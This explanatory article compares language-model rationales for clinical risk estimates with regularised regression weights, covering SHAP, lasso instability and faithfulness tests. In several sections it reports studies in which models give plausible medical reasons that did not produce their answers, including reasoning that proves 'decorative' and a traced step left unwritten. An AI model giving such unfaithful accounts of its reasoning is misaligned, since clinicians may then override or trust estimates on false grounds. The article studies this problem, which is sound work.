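# Can a Language Model's Stated Reasons for a Clinical Risk Estimate Be Trusted? A Comparison with Regularised Regression

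## What would it mean to trust the reasons given with a risk estimate?

Clinical risk prediction means estimating the probability that a patient will have a specified outcome, such as death, kidney injury or readmission to hospital, within a specified time. Statistical models have done this for decades. Researchers now also use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can give a paragraph of reasons along with the estimate. This paragraph, called the stated rationale, resembles a colleague's written justification for a judgement, but it may or may not describe what produced the estimate.

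Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Predicting Postoperative Acute Kidney Injury*, put a rationale of this sort next to a more conventional explanation. They used the records of 2,649 patients aged 65 and over from two Chinese hospitals and a public South Korean database. About half of the patients had developed acute kidney injury, a rapid loss of kidney function, within seven days of an operation. The team had OpenAI's GPT-4o and several other models sort the patients into high and low risk. A figure on interpretability has two panels. The first shows a patient description and a language model's rationale, which works through the risk factors and ends in a prediction. The second charts SHAP values for XGBoost, a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. A SHAP value is a feature's share of one prediction, computed by averaging its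 effect over combinations of the other features. In the chart, a long anaesthetic and high cystatin C (a blood marker of poor kidney function) increased the estimate.

The SHAP chart shows how far each feature moved XGBoost's output, not whether long anaesthetics damage kidneys. GPT-4o's rationale does make medical claims, and because it comes before the prediction, it also implies that these considerations led the model to predict "high risk". Zhu and colleagues prefer the rationale because they find it easier to read and argue that it may mean more clinically, since a language model draws on textbooks and guidelines while SHAP may pick up correlations with no causal basis. Even if both points are right, the rationale could have little to do with GPT-4o's prediction. The paper reports no test of this connection, and the chart can't serve as one because it explains a different model.

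The way the team obtained its example rationales is a reason for caution. The team gave GPT-4o patient descriptions together with the known outcomes and had it write, under physicians' supervision, the reasoning that led to those outcomes. Physicians then picked ten of these texts as worked examples for the prompt, so the examples GPT-4o had to imitate were justifications written after the fact. Its rationales for new patients were not after-the-fact justifications in the same way, because it did not have the outcomes and wrote its reasons before its prediction.

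GPT-4o was a respectable predictor. With the ten examples, it classified 63.7% of patients correctly at the hospital in Suzhou and 68.7% at the hospital in Henan, while guessing would score about 50%. The best conventional model scored 63.9% in Suzhou but only 58.3% in Henan. The conventional models included a logistic regression, which scored 63.2% in Suzhou, within a point of XGBoost. The figure omits the regression's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies each feature, which would have shown directly how it reached each estimate.

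### The number and how each kind of model produces it

A clinical risk model uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability that they have a disease or will develop one. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, which estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers built it on data from 5,909 patients. A later study tested it on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

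Such a test mainly measures discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who have the event above those who do not. The usual measure is the AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen patient with the event than to a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 means the model ranks patients no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks them perfectly. ADNEX scored 0.91. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients with an estimate of 20% have the event.

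A model can have good discrimination without good calibration, or the reverse. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would not change the AUC, because the patients' ranking would stay the same. But a woman's estimate of 60% would become 0.6%, far below the 10% at which surgeons are often advised to choose the more extensive operation. Zhu and colleagues' language models returned only "high risk" or "low risk", so there were no probabilities to calibrate. The team had also selected roughly equal numbers of patients with and without kidney injury. A model that learned probabilities from that sample would overstate the risk on any ward where kidney injury is less common.

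A language model is a neural network, typically with billions of adjustable parameters, whose basic training is to predict missing or following words from their context (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025, *Explainability of Large Language Models*). It works on text, so the patient's record has to be converted first. In the usual sequence, set out in *From Token to Token Pair* (2026), software turns each entry in the record into a phrase or sentence, splits the result into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adds a question. The model generates an answer one token at a time, and another program extracts the prediction from that answer. The question can be very simple. One prompt in *From Hazard Functions to Language Space* (2026) contains a statement that the model is a survival model and a request for only the one-year risk, as a number between 0 and 1. Developers can also take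 a probability from the model's internal scores for the next token instead of using a written number, as *TRIAGE* (2026) does in its preliminary study.

If the prompt also asks for reasons, the model generates them the same way it generates the rest of its output, either before or after the risk estimate. Reasoning text that comes before the answer is called chain of thought. No step in this process identifies which entries in the record affected the estimate and copies them into the explanation. The stated reasons might still match those entries, but showing that they do requires evidence.

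### Accurate, correct, plausible, faithful

Praise for a model's "reasoning" tends to conflate four properties. An estimate is accurate if it discriminates well and is well calibrated. The reasons given for it are medically correct if their claims about the body and its diseases are true, plausible if they seem reasonable to the reader, and faithful if they reflect what actually produced the prediction. The last two terms come from the computer scientists Jacovi and Goldberg. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* applies their definitions to biomedicine and treats plausibility as desirable but not essential, and faithfulness as a requirement.

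In practice, calling a rationale faithful is a claim about what the model would have estimated from a different record. If the stated main reason for a high estimate is creatinine (a waste product of muscle that the kidneys clear from the blood), a different creatinine level should have produced a different estimate.

An invented patient shows how much the four can differ. He is 78 and very thin, and has just had bowel surgery. His creatinine is normal. Of every 100 patients like him, 30 develop acute kidney injury.

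| Estimate and stated reason | The one property that holds | Why the others fail |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, because he is left-handed | Accurate | Handedness has no bearing on the kidneys and no doctor would think so. Changing it in the record leaves the estimate at 30%. |
| 70%, because a normal creatinine can hide weak kidneys in a man with so little muscle | Medically correct | The estimate is far too high. A doctor who finds a normal creatinine reassuring takes the remark for a slip. Deleting the muscle loss from the record changes nothing. |
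| 5%, because a low-dose dopamine infusion protected his kidneys | Plausible | The estimate is far too low. Many doctors once believed in this use of dopamine, but trials found no protection. Deleting the infusion changes nothing. |
| 5%, because he is in bed 12 | Faithful | The estimate is far too low and the reason is absurd. But it is the real one: with bed 14 in the record, the estimate rises to 40%. |

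*Evaluating Explainability*, a framework for assessing explanations in medical imaging, describes a classifier that uses patient information in the background of a scan to tell sick patients from healthy ones. An explanation that highlights the background is implausible, but it accurately shows what the classifier relies on, which a hospital would want to know before using it.

In the best-known real case, a model was accurate and its workings were visible, but it was still medically wrong. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones at home. One system learned that asthma lowers the risk of death, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked. A logistic regression learned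 the same thing, but its developers could see the weight on asthma and change it. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* points out that the model correctly predicted who would survive with normal hospital care, and that the trouble began when people used it to decide who could do without that care. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in intensive-care records from the 2010s. The risk of death was highest at moderately raised creatinine and fell sharply at very high levels, where patients more often received continuous dialysis. A faithful explanation of a model trained on such data would have to report that a very high creatinine adds less to the estimate than a moderately high one.

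With language models, the worry is instead that the stated reasons are correct and plausible but have no effect on the answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) gave six models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, had them list the clinical concepts behind each answer, then deleted those concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. For a question about a newborn with a heart defect, a cleft palate and a small jaw, GPT-4o-mini cited both the heart defect and the facial features, but only deleting the heart defect changed its answer. Over the whole set, only 23.3% of cited concepts changed the answer when deleted. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models answered 86% to 92% of 100 exam questions correctly, and blanking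 out a step of their stated reasoning changed the answer about 10% of the time.

These percentages probably make the rationales look worse than they are. Exam questions often contain several findings that point to the same diagnosis, so a model could use all of them and still keep its answer when one is removed. This redundancy might also explain why Bolla and colleagues found that cited concepts mattered less for correct answers (a score of 0.21, against 0.40 for incorrect ones) and less on easy questions. Still, the results give no grounds for inferring faithfulness from accuracy, since the more accurate answers did no better on the test. A panel of doctors grading the text could not establish faithfulness either. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that a checklist can verify what a model stated but not why, so a test of faithfulness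 has to change something and observe the effect. Risk estimates suit such tests better than exam answers do, because a probability can fall from 30% to 26% where a multiple-choice answer would stay the same.

### What a clinician does with the reasons

The reasons given with a risk estimate help a clinician decide when to override it only if they reflect what produced it. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of kidney injury at 40%, and its rationale cites a creatinine of 180 µmol/L. The doctor knows that the laboratory mixed up two samples and that the true value is 80. If creatinine drove the estimate, she is right to set the estimate aside. But if the estimate came from the length of the anaesthetic, the laboratory error doesn't affect it, and by overriding it she may withhold monitoring from a patient who needs it. An unfaithful rationale can also leave out a factor that mattered. If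 the wrong creatinine inflates the estimate but the rationale mentions only age and diabetes, she has no cue to object.

Clinicians describe using explanations in this way. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 16 HIV care staff in South Carolina who had tried a prototype showing each patient's risk of treatment failure and the factors behind it. One would open the explanation only when the model's risk level disagreed with their own impression. Another would act on it directly, addressing transport first if the lack of it accounted for half of a patient's risk. Unlike the first use, the second requires the factor to be a real cause of the patient's risk as well as a real influence on the estimate. The asthma case shows that an influence on the estimate need not be a cause of the risk. The interview study is small, and its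 prototype was a mock-up with preset risk levels, so it records only what clinicians expect to do.

A senior doctor in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, another interview study, said that a plausible explanation would oblige them to rethink their view. A plausible explanation would presumably have the same effect even if it had no connection to the estimate.

Regulation in the United States relies on the same idea. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) exempts some decision-support software from its rules for medical devices. One condition for exemption, according to the FDA's non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is that health professionals can "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The guidance notes that it helps to see clearly how the logic applied to the individual patient,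 and it warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on suggestions from an automated system. A professional who reviewed an unfaithful rationale would not be reviewing the basis of the estimate. The opposing view is that a doctor can act on estimates without knowing the reasons for them, provided their accuracy has been validated in patients like her own.

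## What do the weights of a regularised regression explain?

A doctor who learns that a creatinine result was wrong needs to know what the risk estimate would have been with the correct result. If the estimate came from a regression, she can work this out on a calculator, because the software used the same weights to calculate the risk.

### From weights to a risk

Logistic regression is the usual choice for outcomes that either happen or don't. It works with the odds, which are the probability of the outcome divided by the probability that it does not happen. The model sets the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, equal to a weighted sum:

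log-odds = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

Each x is a feature of the patient, and the β in front of it is that feature's weight. The intercept, β₀, is the log-odds of a patient whose features all equal zero. The software then converts the log-odds to a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

A log-odds of 0 means a risk of 50%, and a log-odds of −3 means a risk of about 5%.

Suppose a hospital uses this invented model for kidney injury after surgery:

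log-odds = −3.0 + 0.5 × (decades over 65) + 0.8 × (diabetes) + 0.6 × (creatinine) + 0.4 × (emergency surgery)

Diabetes and emergency surgery count as 1 if present and 0 if absent. Creatinine enters the model as the number of standard deviations above the average. A 75-year-old patient with diabetes comes in for planned surgery with creatinine two standard deviations above the average.

| Feature | This patient | Reference | Weight | Contribution |
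|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 75 | 65 | 0.5 per decade | 0.5 |
| Diabetes | Yes | No | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Creatinine | 2 deviations high | Average | 0.6 per deviation | 1.2 |
| Surgery | Elective | Elective | 0.4 if emergency | 0 |

Each contribution is a weight times the patient's distance from a reference value. The contributions add up to 2.5, which raises the log-odds from −3.0 to −0.5 and the risk to 38%. They account for the whole change because the table writes out the software's calculation, so checking whether the explanation is faithful requires no experiment. If the patient's creatinine turns out to be average, its contribution falls from 1.2 to zero, which lowers the log-odds to −1.7 and the risk to 15%.

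Contributions add up in log-odds but not in percentage points. The raised creatinine increases this patient's estimated risk from 15% to 38%, but for a 65-year-old without diabetes the increase would be only from 5% to 14%. In both cases the raised creatinine multiplies the odds by 3.3.

The contributions also depend on the reference. Suppose the hospital's surgical patients are 75 on average, a quarter have diabetes and a quarter are emergencies. Compared with that average, this patient's age contributes nothing, diabetes contributes 0.6, creatinine still contributes 1.2, and having elective surgery contributes −0.1. These add up to 1.7, and the average log-odds is −2.2, so the total is −0.5 as before. Both breakdowns are correct, but the earlier one explains why this patient's risk is higher than a healthy 65-year-old's, and this one explains why it is higher than the average patient's.

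The size of a weight depends on the feature's units too. If one standard deviation of creatinine is 30 µmol/L, a developer could write the weight of 0.6 per standard deviation as 0.02 per µmol/L without changing any estimate. Next to the 0.8 for diabetes, 0.02 looks negligible. Ranking features by the size of their weights is therefore misleading unless the features share a scale.

### The same numbers as SHAP values

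Contributions measured from the average patient are also SHAP values if the model is linear and its features are independent. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP, which starts from the model's average output, reveals the patient's features one at a time, and records how much each one changes the expected output. The order can affect these changes, so SHAP averages them over all possible orders.

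In a linear model with independent features, the order makes no difference. Before the method reveals the creatinine, the expected sum contains the weight times the average creatinine. Afterwards it contains the weight times this patient's creatinine. The change is the same whichever features came earlier, so the average over orders is the same too. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) gives the proof and the resulting formula:

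SHAP value of feature j = βⱼ × (xⱼ − average of xⱼ)

*Interpretabilité des modèles* (2020) shows that these values add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction. For a logistic regression, all this applies to the log-odds but not to the probability, which is not a linear function of the features.

SHAP values for tree ensembles such as XGBoost correspond less directly to the model's calculation. For example, a tree might add 1.0 to the log-odds only when a patient has both diabetes and a high creatinine. To explain the output for such a patient relative to one with neither, SHAP averages over the two orders in which the features can be introduced. If diabetes comes first, it adds nothing and creatinine then adds 1.0. In the opposite order, diabetes gets the 1.0. Each feature therefore gets 0.5, a number that appears nowhere in the tree. Correcting the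 creatinine would lower the log-odds by 1.0, twice its SHAP value. The SHAP values still add up to the model's output for this patient, but finding the effect of a change to the record requires running the model again.

A chart of SHAP values for an average of several models may not describe any of the individual models. Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained neural networks on different resamples of the same patients and averaged their predictions. The average was more stable than any single network, but the networks used the predictors in different ways, so their SHAP values differed.

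Different attribution methods can also assign different importance to the same features of one model, which researchers call the disagreement problem. This happens even in linear models when features are correlated. *Feature Importance* (2023) compares Shapley values, the idea from game theory behind SHAP, with leave-one-covariate-out, which measures how much worse a model predicts without a feature. For a linear model, the leave-one-covariate-out score is the squared weight times the part of the feature's variation that the other features cannot predict. Two blood tests that nearly duplicate each other therefore both score close to zero, since either can replace the other. The Shapley formula gives each about half of their joint importance. It can even assign importance to a feature whose weight is zero, if that feature is correlated with others that the model uses.

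SHAP also has several versions, which differ in how they fill in the features not yet revealed. One version draws them from all patients, while another draws them only from patients who resemble this one on the features already revealed. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that the second version, known as conditional SHAP, splits credit between correlated features. Two analysts can therefore produce different SHAP charts for the same patient and the same regression without either making a mistake, and a language model's description of such a chart will depend on which version the analyst chose. The regression's weights do not depend on that choice, and anyone who has the formula can recalculate the risk estimate without the charts.

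### What the penalty does to the weights

An ordinary regression chooses the weights that make the outcomes in its data most probable. In a small dataset, those weights partly fit accidents of the sample, and the resulting estimates are too extreme: too close to 0 for low-risk patients and too close to 1 for high-risk ones. Regularised regression counters this by charging for large weights. It looks for the weights that minimise

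misfit to the data + λ × penalty

where λ (lambda) sets how much the penalty counts. At λ = 0 the model is an ordinary regression.

| Method | Penalty | Effect on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge | Sum of the squared weights | Shrinks them towards zero, but never exactly to zero |
| Lasso | Sum of the weights' absolute sizes | Shrinks them and sets some to exactly zero |
| Elastic net | A mixture of both | Can set some to zero, but tends to keep correlated features together |

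The difference comes from how each method penalises very small weights. In ridge, the extra penalty for slightly increasing a weight shrinks to almost nothing near zero, so even a barely useful feature keeps some weight. In the lasso, the penalty grows at the same rate however small the weight is, so a feature gets no weight unless it improves the fit by at least that much. *Developing clinical prediction models*, a step-by-step guide, recommends penalties of this kind to prevent overfitting, and notes that dropping predictors makes a model simpler to interpret.

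The penalty deliberately shrinks the weights. If an ordinary regression would give creatinine a weight of 0.9 and the penalty reduces it to 0.6, the model uses 0.6, so a contribution calculated from 0.6 is exact. But 0.6 probably understates how strongly creatinine is associated with kidney injury in these data.

The same caution applies to a weight of zero. *Beyond binary*, a study of mouth cancer, gave a lasso eight candidate predictors but had only 11 patients whose cancer returned or who died. The standard procedure chose a penalty that shrank all eight weights to zero. One of the eight was advanced tumour stage, which no surgeon would consider irrelevant. The lasso had too few events to tell the predictors apart.

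Developers usually choose λ by cross-validation, which means fitting the model on part of the data and testing it on the rest, for many values of λ. They still have to decide what counts as the best result. *Risk factors for prolonged respiratory support in late preterm infants* describes a lasso with 44 candidate predictors. The λ with the smallest prediction error kept 29 of them. A common alternative rule, which accepts slightly more error for a simpler model, kept seven. The team chose a λ in between, which kept about ten, partly because a longer list would be impractical at the bedside. Whether a given factor appeared in the final model therefore depended partly on how many factors the team wanted.

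### Features that share or swap weight

Correlated features cause more trouble for the explanation than for the estimate. Suppose two blood tests, creatinine and cystatin C, rose and fell together perfectly, and the data supported a total weight of 0.6 for the pair. Ridge penalises the sum of the squared weights, so it would split the weight evenly, because two weights of 0.3 give a penalty of 0.18 and a single weight of 0.6 gives 0.36. The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute weights, which is 0.6 in both cases, so its penalty would not favour either arrangement. Real tests are never perfectly correlated, and small chance differences in the data can determine which one the lasso gives the weight to. Every patient's estimate would be about the same either way, but doctors at one hospital would read that creatinine raised the risk, while doctors at another would read that it played no part.

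Leeuwenberg, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) measured this effect by simulation in *Performance of binary prediction models in high-correlation low-dimensional settings*. They imitated data on head and neck cancer patients, whose radiotherapy can cause a dry mouth or difficulty swallowing. The radiation doses to neighbouring organs are often highly correlated. The team used eight methods to build models on each of 100 simulated datasets per setting, and compared settings with high and low correlation. Higher correlation made no visible difference to discrimination or calibration, but it made the lasso's selection of predictors and the signs of their weights less consistent. Ridge was more consistent than the lasso throughout. The team advises against lasso-style selection when predictors are highly correlated, because readers may infer that the included predictors matter more than the excluded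 ones.

Schemet, Groll and Friedrich-Welz (2026), in *Selection instability and coefficient uncertainty in Cox modelling after Lasso selection*, used records of 144 breast cancer patients, 48 of whom died or developed metastases. The candidate predictors were the activity levels of 70 genes. They fitted a Cox regression, a relative of logistic regression that models how fast events occur over time, and the lasso picked four genes. They then used the fitted model to simulate 500 new sets of outcomes for the same patients and ran the lasso on each set with the same λ. It picked exactly those four genes in only three of the 500 runs (0.6%).

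Individual genes were selected more consistently than the set as a whole. One of the four, PRC1, came back in 78% of runs, and the least stable in 49%. Some of the turnover looks like substitution. PRC1 has a correlation of 0.83 with NUSAP1, for instance, so either gene can provide much of the same predictive information. Seventy genes and 48 events are an extreme case, and most bedside risk models have fewer candidates. But *Clinical and Laboratory Prediction of Histopathologically Complicated Acute Appendicitis* found a similar spread with 50 ordinary clinical candidates. The lasso kept heart rate in 99.5% of resamples but C-reactive protein, a routine blood marker of inflammation, in only 34%. The study warns against reading these percentages as a ranking of importance, since several of its predictors were correlated.

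Standard confidence intervals do not reflect this instability, because they are calculated as if the researchers had chosen the features in advance. In Schemet and colleagues' simulations, intervals meant to contain the true weight 90% of the time did so only 68% of the time on average. Repeating the selection within each resample raised this to between 87% and 89%, but made the intervals wider.

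### Small samples

Penalties are least reliable when data are scarce, which is when they are meant to help most. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021), in *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, simulated datasets of 100 to 1,000 patients, 500 datasets at each size, with five variables that predicted the outcome and 15 that did not. They fitted ridge, lasso and elastic net models to each dataset and tested them on 5,000 new patients. Their main measure was the calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model, below 1 if its estimates are too extreme and above 1 if they are too close to the average. In the smallest datasets, some methods produced slopes from about 0 to 5. The chosen λ varied widely between datasets, so some models were shrunk far too much and others far too little. *To tune or not to tune* (2021) found in a study of ridge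 regression that the best λ varied substantially even when it was chosen using every patient's true risk, so better tuning can't remove all of this variation. With more patients, the slopes in Riley and colleagues' simulations stayed much closer to 1 and the three penalties performed about equally well.

Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, tested how much an individual patient's estimate depends on the sample used to build the model. From a trial in heart attack patients, they drew 752 patients, 53 of whom had died, and fitted a lasso to predict death within 30 days, with seven established predictors and 20 columns of random numbers as candidates. They then rebuilt the model on many resamples of the same 752 people. Patients whose original estimate was 30% got estimates ranging from about 10% to 60%.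 The range was wider, about 5% to 70%, for an unpenalised regression with all 27 predictors, so the lasso helped, but not enough to make a single patient's estimate dependable. This was partly because it repeatedly selected some of the random columns and dropped some of the real predictors. With all 40,830 patients and only the seven established predictors, even an unpenalised regression was very stable, and its estimates moved by an average of 0.27 percentage points.

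The weights are still faithful, because each rebuilt model calculates its estimates from its own weights, and the contributions add up in every one. But the instability undermines any broader conclusion, such as that creatinine matters and C-reactive protein doesn't, or that a patient's risk is 30% rather than 50%. A contribution table doesn't show this uncertainty, and its decimals can make the explanation look more certain than it is.

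### Weights read as causes

A weight describes how the outcome varies with a feature among past patients when the model's other features stay the same, not what would happen if a doctor changed that feature. This made the pneumonia model's negative weight on asthma dangerous, since it reflected the intensive care that patients with asthma had received.

Neural networks were more accurate than logistic regression on one of the project's datasets, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77, but the team rejected them, as Caruana and colleagues recount. The team knew how to repair the asthma problem in a neural network but not what else the networks had learned. They might have learned, for example, that pregnancy lowers the risk, because pregnant women also get prompt treatment. In the regression, the team could look for such patterns by reading every weight.

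Repairing a weight still depends on somebody noticing that it is wrong. The asthma weight was easy to catch because any doctor would object to it. When Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more flexible model to 14,199 of the project's patients, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. They suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive treatment, but recommended further investigation before anyone edited those terms. Correlated features also complicate repairs. If developers delete asthma and refit the model, part of its weight may shift to chronic lung disease.

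Radiotherapy planning software can treat a model's weights as causal effects. Some hospitals use models like those that Leeuwenberg and colleagues studied to adjust a treatment plan until the predicted risk of complications is as low as possible. If a lasso has given one organ's dose a weight of zero only because a neighbouring organ's dose carries the same information, lowering the first organ's dose doesn't lower the predicted risk, so the software may not spare that organ. The predictions were accurate for past plans, in which the two doses rose and fell together, but they may be inaccurate for a plan that moves radiation from one organ to the other.

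### A test for explainability, tried on a heart-risk model

Researchers often call regression "inherently explainable" without saying how anyone could check the claim. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, propose a criterion. The developer draws the model as a network of calculations and divides it into parts. For each part, the developer states plainly what it is thought to do and gives evidence that this hypothesis is true of the model. The developer must also explain how the parts combine, up to the final output. A model meets the criterion if such an explanation covers every part and every combination in terms its intended readers can understand.

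By this standard, not every regression is explainable. A developer can correctly describe each weight in a regression with 10,000 features, but saying that all 10,000 add up barely helps a reader understand the model. Unless the features fall into meaningful groups, the explanation fails at the step of combining the parts. Dense neural networks fail earlier, because they have no obvious parts to describe. The criterion is partly subjective, since somebody has to judge whether readers understand the explanation. Merry and colleagues accept this and compare it to the way standards of proof differ between sciences.

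Merry and colleagues applied the criterion to PREDICT and judged that it passes. PREDICT is a pair of Cox regressions, one for women and one for men, that estimate the five-year risk of cardiovascular disease. About a third of New Zealand's general practices use it, and its developers built it on data from 401,752 patients. It has 12 predictors and three interactions, terms that let one feature change the effect of another. The explanation describes each predictor, gathers them into four groups (demographics, biomarkers, behaviour and other illnesses, and treatment), and shows how the groups add up.

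Readers can check the details using the published weights. In the women's model, systolic blood pressure has a weight of 0.0137 per mmHg and diabetes a weight of 0.544. The blood pressure weight is much smaller because it applies to a single mmHg. For a woman of average age who takes no blood pressure drugs, an extra 40 mmHg adds about as much as diabetes does.

Readers with a calculator can also use the weights to find mistakes in the written explanation. Merry and colleagues used an AI tool, Perplexity, to write the first draft, then spent about two hours refining it and reviewed its claims by hand, but some errors remained. The text puts the extra risk of former smokers at 15–25%, whereas the model's own figures give 8–9%. It also states that diabetes roughly doubles the risk of a 40-year-old woman, but the weights printed beside that claim give a factor of about 2.5. Readers can't check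 a language model's rationale for its own estimate this way, because it comes without such numbers.

PREDICT's weight for blood pressure drugs describes the model accurately but could mislead a doctor about what the drugs do. A woman of average age, blood pressure and cholesterol, with no other risk factors, has an estimated five-year risk of 1.7%. If her doctor records that she takes blood pressure drugs, the estimate rises to 2.4%, because the drugs have a positive weight of 0.34. Merry and colleagues attribute this to confounding by indication, meaning that doctors prescribe the drugs to people who are already at higher risk. The weight still meets their criterion that an explanation be true of the model, since 0.34 is exactly what the software adds. They note that a model can be "inherently explainable but wrong" about the world. A doctor who took the weight for the effect of the drugs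 might stop a treatment that protects her patient.

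## Does a language model's written reasoning produce its answer?

A table of contributions shows the arithmetic that produced the regression's estimate. A language model's rationale is more text from the network that generated the number, and it may or may not have affected that number. Whether it could have done so depends on how the developers obtain the number and on whether the reasons come before or after it.

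### How the number and the reasons come out

At each step, a language model computes a score for every token it could write next and converts the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It can take the most probable token every time or draw one at random according to the probabilities. The model writes a risk estimate in the same way, so with random draws it can give the same patient 30% on one run and 25% on the next.

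To read the risk from the token probabilities instead, developers end the prompt with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the patient will develop kidney injury within seven days, and look up the scores for "Yes" and "No" as the next token. Ignoring all other tokens,

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score for Yes − score for No)))

A risk can also be calculated from the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". The formula is the one that converts a regression's log-odds into a risk, with the difference between the two scores in place of the weighted sum. If "Yes" scores 1.4 below "No", the risk is about 20%. A risk calculated this way barely varies between runs and can reflect very small changes in the record. But the scores come from a computation with billions of parameters, so there is no short list of contributions to report with them. The result can also differ from the risk the model writes, because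 a model that writes "30%" may not give "Yes" a probability of 0.3.

A rationale can influence the number only if the model writes the rationale first, because the network then processes it when computing the number. If the model writes the number first, the number can influence the rationale. A model that has written "70%" will tend to continue with reasons for a high risk, because it generates them from text that includes that number. If developers instead read the risk from the scores immediately after the prompt and ask for an explanation afterwards, the explanation can't have influenced the estimate either.

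The order of the visible text is a poor guide to whether a reasoning model reached its answer before or after writing the reasons it shows. Developers train these models to write a long chain of thought before they respond, and many companies hide that text or show only a summary. A doctor may see a paragraph of reasons followed by "40%", even though the model wrote "40%" in the hidden text before it wrote that paragraph.

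### Three ways to connect the text and the number

Suppose a model writes that the creatinine is high and the operation was long, and then puts the risk at 40%.

The model may have used its written reasoning to work out the risk estimate. Once it had written "the creatinine is high", that phrase became an input to the computation of everything that followed. If so, a different phrase would have led to a different estimate.

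Alternatively, the same hidden computation may have produced both the text and the number. In that case, the high creatinine in the record produced an internal signal that raised the number and also made the phrase about creatinine likely. The rationale then describes a real influence on the number, even though deleting the phrase would leave the number unchanged.

The model may instead determine its estimate first and then generate text that justifies it. For example, it might estimate a high risk because of the name of the ward, then give the sort of reasons that usually accompany a high risk in medical writing.

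| Connection | If someone alters the written reasons | Are the reasons accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| The text shapes the number | The number changes | Yes, but they may omit other influences |
| Both come from one hidden computation | The number stays the same | They can be |
| The text justifies a settled number | The number stays the same | Only by luck |

One rationale can combine all of these. Researchers can alter the written reasons to see whether they affect the estimate. If the estimate stays the same, the reasons could still be either an accurate report of how the model reached it or an invention. To find out which, researchers have to change something in the prompt, such as a fact about the patient, and check whether the written reasons reflect the effect on the estimate.

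There is direct evidence that language models take steps they do not write down. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, processed a short medical case. A pregnant woman had pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests, and the model had to suggest another symptom to ask about. The researchers looked for patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to recognisable concepts. Patterns for the woman's pregnancy and symptoms activated one for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Pregnancy contributed most, followed by high blood pressure. The pre-eclampsia pattern then activated patterns for visual disturbances and protein in the urine, which matched the model's two most likely answers.

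The researchers then suppressed the pre-eclampsia pattern, and the model's top suggestion changed to loss of appetite. That symptom fits gallbladder disease, a diagnosis that had also been active in the network from the start. So pre-eclampsia had influenced the original answer without appearing in any written reasoning. If the model had afterwards given pre-eclampsia as its reason, the explanation would have been correct but would have played no part in producing the answer. This single case in one small model shows that such unwritten steps occur, but not how often they determine an answer before the written reasoning begins.

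### Damaging the reasoning

The simplest way to find out whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023) did this with general questions, cutting the reasoning short, rewording it or deleting steps. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, applied the method to 14 models answering medical exam questions. Each model first answered a question with its reasoning written out. The team then removed the answer, altered the reasoning but not the question, and had the model continue from there. In different versions of the test, they cut off the later steps, deleted one step, replaced a decisive word, swapped neighbouring steps or inserted an irrelevant sentence.

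The median change in accuracy was about zero when the written reasoning was damaged. Accuracy should have fallen if the answers had depended on that reasoning. GPT-4o scored 85% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 82%, with or without the damage. Only two models lost more than three percentage points, and both had produced unusually short or garbled reasoning before the damage. Nine open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also answered the questions without any written reasoning. Their median accuracy was no worse, and three scored more than ten points higher.

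Steady accuracy doesn't establish that the written reasoning was unimportant. The models still had the whole question, so they could work out the answer again even if the reasoning had produced their original answer. Accuracy also stays the same when one answer becomes wrong and another becomes right. Many exam questions may not need written reasoning. A model probably depends more on its written reasoning when it has to add up the points of a clinical score and convert the total into a risk than when it gives an overall impression.

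Xu and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" if it does not drive the answer. They point out that this is a weaker criticism than calling it unfaithful, because decorative reasoning can still correctly describe what did drive the answer.

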